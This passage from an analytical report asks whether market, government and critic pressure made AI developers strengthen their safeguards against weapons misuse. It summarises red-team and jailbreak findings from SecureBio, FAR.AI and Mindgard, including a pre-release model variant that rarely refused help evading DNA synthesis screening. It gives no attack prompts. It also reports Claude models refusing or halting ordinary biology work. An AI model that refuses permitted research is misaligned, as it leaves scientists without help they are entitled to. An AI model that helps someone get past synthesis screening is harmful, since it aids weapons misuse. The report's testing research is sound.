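Dario Amodei's statements also suggest this. Weeks after telling Kahn that safety and sales go together, he wrote that classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in February he acknowledged a struggle to balance safety with profits. The statements are compatible if reliability earns money and weapons classifiers cost money.

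Customers may reward protection indirectly. Fortune's August analysis lists engineers and investors among the people Anthropic's message convinced. If a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire better engineers, those engineers may build better models, which customers then buy for their performance. Customer surveys would not show this effect. It is also hard to measure because engineers have many other reasons to join a fast-growing company.

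### DeepSeek's users

DeepSeek offers a test of whether weak safeguards drive users away. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% from January 2025 to the end of that September, to about eleven times the January level. Most of that period came after Cisco and Dario Amodei had publicly criticized R1's safeguards.

Users don't seem to have accepted weak safeguards just to save money, since NIST reported that one American model matched the performance of DeepSeek's best model at 35% lower cost on average. Many people probably wanted a model they could run and alter themselves, which they can't do with a hosted model.

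Some businesses may even consider it safer to run a model on their own machines, because they don't have to send confidential data to the developer. But the model then runs without the developer's classifiers, so a company's concern for its own data can lead it to choose a model with less protection for everybody else. Privacy concerns don't always lead businesses to such models, since the executives who preferred closed models also cited data security, which surprised Wang and colleagues.

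Downloads are a crude measure of demand because they are free, they include people who try a model once, and DeepSeek was little known at the start of January. They also do not show how many more people would have used R1 if it had refused weapons requests, although the early popularity of the stricter gpt-oss suggests that refusals made little difference.

Cloud companies had more to lose than individual users, but the large ones still offered R1 within weeks of its release. Microsoft later warned customers on its catalogue page for *DeepSeek-R1-0528* (2025) that R1 is "less aligned" than other models, has a higher risk of producing harmful content and does worse on jailbreak tests. The page for *DeepSeek V3.1* repeats the warning almost word for word. Microsoft runs R1-0528's requests and answers through its own content filter by default, and it recommends that customers test their own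 systems.

Microsoft therefore dealt with DeepSeek's weak safeguards by adding its own filter. This gives the public some protection, because an attacker who uses the model through Microsoft has to get past the filter. But it put little pressure on DeepSeek, which got its models onto a major cloud without improving their safeguards.

### Grok on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds

Microsoft was more cautious with Grok 4. According to Dataconomy (2025), it usually offers OpenAI's new models as soon as they come out, but it spent July 2025 red-teaming Grok 4, and a source called some of the early reports "very ugly". In August it was preparing a private preview for selected customers. When Microsoft announced general availability in September, it said it had spent a month working on safety with xAI, and it turned its content filter on by default.

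This is the clearest case of a large business making a developer wait over safety, though the wait doesn't seem to have been about weapons. Grok had produced a series of pro-Hitler posts on X just before Grok 4 came out, and Dataconomy reports that these caused considerable concern inside Microsoft as it prepared the launch. A model that posts Nazi propaganda is much more likely to embarrass a cloud company than one that answers questions about pathogens, at least until someone uses those answers to cause harm.

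Microsoft may still have influenced xAI's safety documents, since xAI published its first model card while Microsoft was holding the model back. Criticism from journalists and rival researchers could also explain the timing.

Microsoft warns on its catalogue page that Grok 4 may produce kinds of harm that Microsoft's filter doesn't cover, and tells customers to run their own tests before using the model in a product. Microsoft included the filter in Grok 4's price, so the listing doesn't show whether anyone would have paid extra for protection.

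Amazon began offering xAI's models through Bedrock, its main AI service, on June 15, 2026. AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) recommends the model for customer support, web development, legal research and questions about financial documents. About six weeks later, FAR.AI published a leaderboard showing how cheaply people could jailbreak Grok models. Amazon still added Grok 4.6 on August 19, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) promotes it for coding and office work. Grok 4.6 was newer than the models FAR.AI had tested, so Amazon could reasonably have judged it separately.

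In October, Musk's company announced a network of businesses that build products and services around Grok. *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026), published under the company's latest name, SpaceXSI, reports more than 130 participants in the early-access phase. The consulting firm Bain is one of the launch partners. Many established businesses were therefore willing to be publicly associated with Grok, but the number doesn't show how many customers use the model, since it comes from an advertisement and counts firms that hope to earn money from Grok.

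No customer appears to have said publicly that it left DeepSeek or xAI because of weak weapons safeguards. Companies rarely explain why they change suppliers, so a few may have left for that reason without saying so.

### The biologists Claude refused

Many biologists want a model that refuses less, because classifiers can flag their ordinary work as suspicious. Daniela Amodei's remark that nobody asks for a less safe product is therefore not quite true of them.

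In September 2026, the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models about a standard method in Quick's field, clinical metagenomics, which identifies microbes by sequencing the DNA in a patient's sample. The method breaks open the human cells in a sample so that a laboratory can remove the human DNA and see the microbes more clearly. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while every other model answered, including Anthropic's older Opus 5. The table shows the results for Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek.

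| Model | Effort setting | Quick's grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Maximum | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Maximum | 85% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 75% | $2.15 |
| Kimi K3 | High | 75% | $0.61 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 60% | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | Refused | $0.02 |

The comparison used one prompt and one judge, Quick, who also wrote the question. The open models beat Opus 5 only at their maximum setting, which the researchers didn't try with Claude. At the high setting, Opus 5 tied with Kimi and did better than DeepSeek. This isn't enough to rank the models, but it does show why a biologist might be annoyed, since an open model gave a good answer for five cents and the newest Claude model gave none.

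Constantinides and Quick also found Claude's refusals erratic. In the same week that Opus refused to explain basic terms from genetics, it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. If that experience is typical, some of the irritation comes from poorly targeted safeguards rather than strict ones, and Anthropic could reduce that irritation without giving attackers more help.

The early biology safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sometimes stopped users' sessions halfway through a harmless task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026). Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate allowed questions from restricted ones, with advice from experts, and announced the looser version in August. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it remained unsuitable for professional research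 and drug development. A drug company could therefore use Claude for its paperwork, as Novo Nordisk does, but could not use Fable 5 to design a molecule.

Customer complaints were probably one reason for this change. There is no equally clear case of customers persuading a developer to strengthen its safeguards against weapons.

Constantinides and Quick advise biologists to find a backup model for the tasks Claude refuses, which is a milder response than giving up on Claude. Many large companies could easily do the same, since 81% of those surveyed by Wang and colleagues already tested or used models from at least three families. Anthropic may then lose one task instead of a whole account when Claude refuses by mistake. Using several models also limits the reward for good safeguards, because a business that admires Claude's caution can keep using Grok or DeepSeek for other work.

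### Signs of demand

Businesses can now get more information about misuse protection than they could in early 2025. In June 2025, Microsoft started ranking the models in its cloud catalogue by safety (Liu, 2025, *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*). The main ranking uses HarmBench, the benchmark behind Cisco's test of R1, but Microsoft merged the benchmark's categories into broader groups, so buyers couldn't see how a model did on weapons alone.

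A separate Microsoft ranking measures how much a model knows about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, but not whether it refuses to share that knowledge. Verdict presented the safety ranking as a response to customers' worries about data and privacy, so Microsoft may have included the weapons tests because suitable public benchmarks existed, not because buyers had asked for them.

A larger effort began in late 2026. In October, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced a white paper from Microsoft and Nvidia with a shared list of the risks businesses take on when they use open-weight models. On December 1, Artificial Analysis launched an Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy with those two companies and about two dozen other partners. It sorts risks into cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. Weapons that could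 cause mass casualties appear under content, alongside self-harm and child safety.

Weapons are a small part of that list, but Artificial Analysis included them in its first Safety Index and postponed bias and data privacy. It says its partners identified the harms in the index as the ones that concern them most. This is probably the best sign so far that businesses see weapons as their problem too, but it is not a very strong one, since weapons may have come first because they are easier to score. Artificial Analysis also wanted to start with harms that nearly everyone condemns, and it left out bias and privacy partly because the right answer there depends on judgement or context.

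The partners are also mostly companies that sell AI models, data or security products, not the banks, hospitals and retailers that buy them. None of the ten developers in SecureBio's test is on the list. The partners may be responding to their customers or hoping to create a market.

Nvidia released a related set of tools, Model Risk Bench, on the same day. Businesses can use the tools to look for a model's weaknesses, train the model further to fix them and test it again, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026). Cisco contributed models and tools for tasks such as protecting personal information and checking content. The interpretability company Goodfire is developing monitors that check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful intent.

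These tools could make a company's own copy of an open model safer, but an attacker can still download the unchanged original. They might also reduce the pressure on developers, since a business that can add its own safeguards has less reason to demand them from its supplier. Nvidia also expects businesses to use the results to choose between models. That would give developers a stronger incentive if buyers rejected the models that did badly on weapons.

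## Whether governments penalized weak safeguards

Private customers gave DeepSeek and xAI little reason to improve their protection against weapons misuse. Governments could have given the companies a stronger reason, because governments buy AI services for thousands of offices and write the laws that govern their sale.

Many governments penalized DeepSeek, but nearly always because a Chinese company was handling users' data. xAI sold Grok to the US government within days of releasing it without a system card. Laws in Europe and California probably influenced which safety documents xAI published and when, but there is much less evidence that any government made a developer's models harder to misuse.

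### Why governments banned DeepSeek

The bans began ten days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

| Government | Date | Action | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 30, 2025 | Restricted DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data | Data protection |
| Taiwan | February 3, 2025 | Barred government agencies from using DeepSeek | Leaks to China, copyright, censorship, bias |
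| Australia | February 4, 2025 | Ordered it off government devices | Data collection, control by a foreign government |
| Virginia | February 11, 2025 | Banned it on state devices and networks | Chinese access to data, security flaws, failure to block harmful prompts |
| South Korea | February 15, 2025 | Downloads stopped for about two months during a privacy investigation | Data protection |
| Texas and New York | Early 2025 | Banned it on state devices | Espionage, foreign surveillance, censorship |
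| US Congress | December 2025 | Barred the Pentagon from using it | Country of origin and foreign control |
| US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | July 24, 2026, published in October | Ordered civilian agencies to remove it | Data reaching China, possible malware |

Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, announced its order against DeepSeek in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). DeepSeek had told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, an answer the authority found entirely unsatisfactory.

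Information Age's *DeepSeek ban extended to federal govt devices* reports that Australia's Home Affairs secretary, Stephanie Foster, gave similar reasons. She was worried about how much data DeepSeek collected and what a foreign government might order the company to do. The government's cybersecurity envoy said the main risks of such apps were leaks of private information, inaccurate or politically biased answers, and malware. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists the DeepSeek direction alongside similar ones about TikTok and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, so officials were using an existing procedure for foreign software they distrusted.

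Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs also relied on existing rules, dating from 2019, when it classed DeepSeek as a risky product because it was Chinese and might send data abroad (*DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*). The premier added concerns about copyright, censorship and biased training data (Taipei Times, 2025).

In the United States, NASA and the Navy blocked DeepSeek early on, according to Fortune (2025). The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* reports that the Commerce Department also blocked it. The sponsors of a bill to ban it from all federal devices talked about stolen data, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Governor Greg Abbott warned of "malicious espionage operations" in the Office of the Texas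 Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps*. SUNY, New York's state university system, sent its campuses a memo passing on the state governor's concerns about foreign surveillance and censorship.

Virginia is a partial exception. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* reports that the governor cited studies finding that DeepSeek was vulnerable to jailbreaks and failed to block harmful prompts. Those are failures of misuse safeguards, and the governor issued the order less than two weeks after Cisco published its test of R1. But harmful prompts include requests for help with fraud or harassment as well as weapons, and the governor listed these failures alongside unencrypted data and possible access by the Chinese government. Virginia could easily have issued the same order on privacy grounds alone, as other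 states did.

The device bans also did little to prevent misuse. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025) applies to state equipment and networks, so someone who wanted help growing a pathogen could still download R1 at home. Such bans protect officials from a supplier they don't trust. The bans could still have put commercial pressure on DeepSeek if better safeguards would have got them lifted, but the concern was where the company is based, which safeguards would not change.

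### Federal bans based on ownership

In early 2025, governments might have overlooked weapons misuse because they had little evidence about it. That excuse was weaker for the US government after September, when CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak. CAISI tested them with requests about hacking and scams, but a government worried about misuse had reason to ask how the models would respond to requests about weapons.

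In December, Congress passed a defence law that bars the Pentagon from using DeepSeek under section 1532. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that the ban also covers High Flyer, the trading firm that founded DeepSeek, and AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that it covers systems under foreign influence or control and also binds contractors. The definitions summarized in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* depend on who developed a system and who controls that company, so whether a model refuses or answers weapons requests does not affect whether the ban applies to it.

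DHS extended the restrictions to civilian agencies in an order dated July 24, 2026, which it published three months later. Agencies had to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had, including other companies' products built with its models. They could ask for an exception within 60 days if they had a compelling reason. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the order.

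DHS worried that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have broad powers to enter private companies' systems. It also warned that the models might contain malware and that researchers had found critical flaws in the iPhone app. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) and *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) report similar concerns. None of these three accounts lists the risk of people using DeepSeek to build weapons, although CAISI had published its results ten months before the order.

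In 2025, a US interagency committee approved a harsher penalty for DeepSeek: adding it to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to a foreign firm. Reuters' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Nothing suggests that better safeguards would have affected the decision.

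### What DeepSeek changed for South Korea

The best evidence of how DeepSeek responds to a specific government request comes from South Korea. DeepSeek paused downloads of its app there in February 2025 while it worked with the privacy regulator, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). The regulator found that the company had sent Korean users' data, including the full text of their prompts, abroad without their consent.

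Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) describes the changes DeepSeek made over the next two months. In March the company let users opt out of having their data used for training and submitted a new privacy policy. It stopped the contested transfer of prompts on April 10. It also added age checks, fixed several security flaws and removed a clause about recording how users type, which it said it had never done. The app returned to Korean stores on April 28, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025).

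A month later, DeepSeek released R1-0528, which later did badly in CAISI's test. The company had made several privacy changes within weeks, but had left its misuse safeguards weak despite public criticism from Cisco and Amodei. The obvious difference is that the Korean regulator named particular privacy faults while the app was unavailable in its market, whereas nobody with comparable power had asked DeepSeek to make its models refuse weapons requests.

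Adding an opt-out button and a privacy policy is easier than retraining a model to withstand jailbreaks. But DeepSeek had also trained its models to avoid political topics, as Chinese law requires. The company met specific government demands that it could not easily ignore, even when that meant changing the model.

### Grok and Claude as government purchases

The US Defense Department agreed to buy from xAI before the company had published any safety tests of its newest model. On July 14, 2025, five days after xAI released Grok 4, the department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI published Grok 4's system card more than five weeks later.

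The department gave all four companies agreements with the same ceiling, in the month when the Future of Life Institute found detailed weapons tests from Anthropic and none from xAI. The size of the agreements therefore doesn't show that the department valued published evidence about misuse. However, officials may have seen test results in private, and they must have started negotiating well before the launch.

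The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, made its own deal with xAI that September, letting agencies use Grok for 42 cents each until March 2027. By then xAI had published a model card and a safety framework, so this purchase doesn't show the same indifference to missing documents. Given the timing, the prospect of federal sales may have encouraged xAI to publish them, though Microsoft and the company's critics were also pressing it to do so during the same weeks.

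xAI does seem to have come close to losing this sale for a different reason. WIRED reported in August 2025 that GSA had dropped xAI from an earlier round of deals after Grok praised Hitler, and later that month that the White House wanted Grok made available again. As with Microsoft's delay, a buyer hesitated over offensive posts that everyone could see, and the sale eventually went ahead.

The government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic had much larger consequences for the company. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on how the military could use Claude, and the Pentagon wanted them removed. President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply-chain risk". Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the same language appears in the 2018 purchasing law that lets officials exclude a supplier from federal contracts. DHS later used that law against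 DeepSeek. When JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* appeared, the government had not publicly issued a formal order against Anthropic under the law.

The dispute concerned military uses, so it isn't evidence that the government objected to Claude's refusals about pathogens. It does show that federal buyers can put severe pressure on a developer when they care about what its model will and won't do, and in this case they wanted fewer restrictions. Anthropic, which had the best results on SecureBio's biology test, faced the loss of federal business while xAI kept adding customers. Protection against mass-casualty misuse was not the reason for either outcome.

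### Rules with a date attached

Lawmakers can require safeguards that buyers don't ask for. Three sets of rules applied to at least some lagging developers, and each came with dates, so one can check whether the companies changed their practices around those times.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models and asks developers to assess and reduce severe risks, including those from chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

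Signing the code did not reliably indicate strong protection. Mistral signed the entire code and about four months later released Mistral Large 3, which answered nearly everything in SecureBio's test and was one of the least protected models tested. Mistral may not have considered the model powerful enough for the code's safety chapter to apply, and the European Commission could not yet fine anyone.

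California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is not much for a company the size of SpaceX. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and R1 was trained with far fewer.

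SB 53 lets each company decide how strong its safeguards should be. A developer can comply by publishing a vague framework and following it, so the law is better suited to getting developers to publish missing documents than to getting them to strengthen weak refusals.

The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 29, 2026, is the newest of the three. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The Accord includes Meta, which refused the European code, and SpaceX, which makes Grok, but not Mistral or the Chinese developers.

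### What changed near the deadlines

| Deadline | What developers did around then | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2025: first EU duties for general-purpose AI | xAI published its final framework and first system card on August 20 | Criticism of Grok 4's launch, Microsoft's safety review, xAI's own missed deadline |
| January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect | xAI replaced its framework on December 31 | The EU safety chapter |
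| August 2, 2026: the Commission can fine developers under the AI Act | xAI adopted terms from the EU code on June 30; Google added a biology filter by July 2; Grok 4.5 resisted biology jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3 | SB 53, tests by SecureBio and FAR.AI |
| December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027: Accord deadlines | Too early to know | |

The clearest apparent response to a law is xAI's new framework. SB 53 required a published framework from January 1, and xAI issued one the day before. The company had been late with its previous framework, so the law probably influenced the timing. However, the new version kept the same basic refusal policy, and Grok 4.5 was still easy to jailbreak in July.

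European law is a weaker explanation for what xAI published in August 2025. The AI Act gave models already on the market when its new duties began until August 2027 to comply, and Grok 4 had come out three weeks earlier. The June 2026 revision is more clearly a response to Europe, because xAI adopted the code's terms about a month before the Commission could start issuing fines.

The summer of 2026 is also the only one of these periods in which the models themselves became measurably better protected. The threat of European fines may have contributed to Google's filter and to Grok 4.5's stronger biology safeguards. But SecureBio and FAR.AI were testing both companies' models in the same months, and both companies had already been working on biology, so it is impossible to tell from the dates how much each factor contributed.

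SB 53's effect on documents may not have lasted, either. The launch post for Grok 4.7 linked to no system card, although the law had been in force for nearly nine months. That doesn't prove a violation, since the company could have published the required report elsewhere. The Accord's deadlines also can't explain Grok 4.7's new safeguards, because the model came out eight days before the companies signed.

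A search of the official notices and news coverage of the DeepSeek bans found no fine, refused sale or lost contract that a government attributed to weak protection against mass-casualty weapons. Virginia's order came closest. The search did not cover European or Californian enforcement records or xAI's federal contracts, so such a case could exist there. A regulator could also have pressed a company privately, as the Korean commission did for weeks before it published its findings.

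## Whether critics and outside testers changed developers' behaviour

Governments rarely asked developers for stronger protection against weapons misuse, but others did. Rival researchers complained publicly about xAI, legislators wrote letters, and outside testers told developers where their safeguards failed. None of them could fine a company or take a model off the market, but they could embarrass a developer or point out faults it could fix.

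The clearest improvements followed private reports from testers with pre-release access. After public criticism, companies sometimes soon published a missing document, though they were usually under other pressures too. It is much more difficult to find a case where public criticism made a model harder to misuse.

### Rival researchers and Grok 4

Within about a week of Grok 4's release in July 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized xAI on X. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*. Barak said that xAI had published no system card and no tests for dangerous capabilities, and that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless".

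Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to post because he worked at a competitor, "but it's not about competition". Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues" with their own safety reporting, though he didn't mention any at Anthropic. He argued that those companies, unlike xAI, at least tested their models before release and documented the results.

Marks couldn't have known that xAI had run no tests, and the company's adviser Dan Hendrycks denied that this was true. Marks's complaint about documentation was stronger, because nobody outside the company could answer the questions he raised. Nolan quotes him wondering which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards.

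xAI published the Grok 4 card on August 20, about five weeks later. The criticism may have helped, but so may xAI's Seoul commitments, its overdue safety framework, Microsoft's safety review and, less plausibly, the new European rules.

The Seoul commitments can't be the whole explanation, because they were already in force when xAI released Grok 3 without a card. Criticism grew louder between February and August, but other things changed too. xAI released the card and the framework on the same day, which suggests it was finishing overdue work and not just answering Barak and Marks.

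xAI showed little interest in debating its critics. About two weeks after the framework came out, the author of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* had not heard from the company.

### Did people discount the criticism?

Hendrycks disputed the facts, not the critics' motives, although a company can easily dismiss a competitor's complaint as marketing. Barak presumably raised the subject himself for that reason. At least one legislator's staff took the complaint seriously. In a press release about Grok's antisemitic posts, Senator John Hickenlooper's office repeated Marks's sentence about missing documentation almost word for word. It named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that followed best practice, omitting Marks's reservation about OpenAI.

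A rival's criticism deserves more trust when others can check it. Dario Amodei's early criticism of DeepSeek relied on a test that Anthropic had not published, so his interest in the outcome was a strong reason for caution. By contrast, anyone could confirm that xAI had not published a system card.

Rivals can also be wrong about the companies they cite as better examples. Barak listed DeepSeek among the developers that usually publish safety information. That same month, the Future of Life Institute found no safety tests in DeepSeek's technical report on R1.

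### Letters from legislators

Legislators on both sides of the Atlantic wrote about xAI and Google, but mostly not about mass-casualty weapons.

| Date | From | To | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2025 | 14 US senators and two House members | xAI | Antisemitic posts by Grok |
| 2025 | Senator Elizabeth Warren | US Defense Secretary | The Pentagon's work with xAI |
| August 29, 2025 | 60 British parliamentarians | Google DeepMind | Late and thin safety reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
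| February 2026 | Senate Democrats led by Jon Ossoff | US Defense Secretary | Holocaust denial, racism and sexual deepfakes of children |
| March 16, 2026 | Senator Elizabeth Warren | US Defense Secretary | Grok's access to classified systems |

The British letter was the most relevant to catastrophic misuse, because Google would describe its tests for dangerous capabilities in the missing reports. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the activist group PauseAI published the letter. The signatories accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name the outside testers and say when they did their testing.

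Google published most of its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro before the letter. It released the model on March 25 without a model card, which Fortune (2025) criticized on April 9. Google published a six-page card about a week later and, according to TIME, a 17-page version with specific test results on April 28. It released a longer report in late June, two months before the letter.

The early press criticism could have influenced the April documents, or Google may have been following its own plan. It had called the first release a preview, and in May it said that a fuller report would come with the final version. The letter's one visible result was that Google told TIME its external testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and the UK's AI Security Institute. It had previously referred only to "third-party external testers". Google had given the institute the model only after the public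 release, which partly supported the signatories' complaint. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments.

In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Hickenlooper's office published, American lawmakers from both parties asked Elon Musk what safety tests xAI had completed before it updated Grok. That question is broad enough to include tests for weapons, but the follow-up questions are all about antisemitism and violence against Jews, so xAI could have answered them without mentioning biology. The lawmakers wanted a reply by August 11, nine days before xAI published its card, so their letter is another possible reason for the card's timing.

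The other three letters went to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was buying Grok. Covering Warren's first letter, DefenseScoop cited a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had added safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, while xAI had not mentioned any. This was the closest the American exchanges came to discussing catastrophic misuse. Ossoff's group wrote about offensive and sexual content, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats question Pentagon’s use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism* (2026). Warren's office says in *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026) that she feared Grok's weak guardrails could endanger troops and expose classified systems to attack.

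Writing to the Pentagon, as xAI's customer, was a sensible way to put pressure on the company, but the Pentagon kept using Grok after the first letter. By March 2026 it was giving Grok access to classified systems.

Legislators probably wrote about hateful posts and sexual images because anyone could see them. Visible outputs like these can also get testers attention. Mindgard, the security company that jailbroke two Kimi models, also tested Grok, and Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) covered Mindgard's findings about images. A model that is willing to answer questions about pathogens gives the public nothing comparable to see.

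### A fault found three weeks before launch

The best-documented case of a tester changing a safeguard comes from OpenAI. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its first findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether an AI agent will help someone evade the checks that DNA synthesis companies run on orders. Earlier OpenAI models refused every request in this test even with their classifiers switched off, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers refused only 2.1%.

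After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, again without classifiers. SecureBio received updated launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later.

SecureBio's report is by far the most likely reason OpenAI fixed the weakness, because it described that specific weakness and OpenAI corrected it within days. OpenAI might have noticed the problem by itself, since its earlier models had refused these requests. The dates alone make this case stronger evidence of outside influence than anything in the Grok 4 episode.

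The fix made less difference to ordinary users than one might infer from the numbers, because every variant with its normal safeguards on had already refused all the requests. The model's own refusals matter when somebody jailbreaks the classifiers, or when OpenAI turns them off for a researcher with trusted access. SecureBio also checked the fix on the same test that had revealed the fault, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to a different dangerous task.

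FAR.AI describes a similar episode in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). Its testers got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and OpenAI addressed the weakness before release. FAR.AI also reported serious weaknesses in the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and worked with Anthropic to reduce them. FAR.AI asks for donations in the newsletter, so it had a reason to emphasize its influence. It also gives no before-and-after figures for these changes.

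### A repair that did not last

FAR.AI also showed that a developer can fix one model and then release a worse one. In 2025 it tested whether public models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, such as that they should join an extremist movement. The test did not cover weapons, but FAR.AI gave the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so their responses can be compared.

At first, newer models from all three companies attempted harmful persuasion far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. FAR.AI credited its disclosure for fixes at OpenAI and Google. But all three companies released new models around that time, and some of the improvement may have come from general safety training.

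In a later paper, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted harmful persuasion less than 10% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever refused. Google had evidently not carried the improvement over to its next model. A company that adds each reported failure to the tests it runs before every release would probably have caught this.

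### Mindgard's unanswered emails

Moonshot responded to Mindgard much more slowly than OpenAI did to SecureBio. Mindgard told Moonshot by email on July 27, 2026, that it had jailbroken the two Kimi models, and wrote again a week later. It published its findings on September 12. Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment that month, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), an account of the BBC's story by the news site bdnews24. Moonshot then opened an internal review and said it welcomed outside scrutiny.

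Moonshot did not answer the private emails reporting the problem for more than a month, until the prospect of a BBC story prompted a reply. This is good evidence that the press can get a company's attention, but it doesn't show that the company's safeguards improved.

In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking material from the training data. Mindgard's report explains that change poorly, because its most alarming findings concerned biological weapons and assassinations. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) fits better. It dealt specifically with hacking, and the American and British institutes published it four days before Mindgard's first email.

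The Chinese government may also have influenced Moonshot. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, notes that about a week before the launch, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws. Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before then, so the proposal probably came too late to affect that choice, unless the company knew it was coming.

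Moonshot's new model was still vulnerable to jailbreaks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when a simple jailbreak was used. The paper came out on November 9, about six weeks after news of Moonshot's review. Moonshot had told Mindgard that its models usually refused such requests, and the new model did refuse most direct ones, but Mindgard's warning had been about jailbreaks.

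### Google and xAI after the leaderboard

FAR.AI combined private and public pressure in July 2026. Before FAR.AI published the leaderboard, Timm and colleagues sent the frontier companies an unredacted report so the companies could correct errors and improve their security. They also privately gave Google and xAI full transcripts of successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI published the ranking on July 29. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says FAR.AI hoped companies would compete to do better.

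Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, responded publicly to the criticism. He said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity, and that the company was constantly improving its safeguards. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

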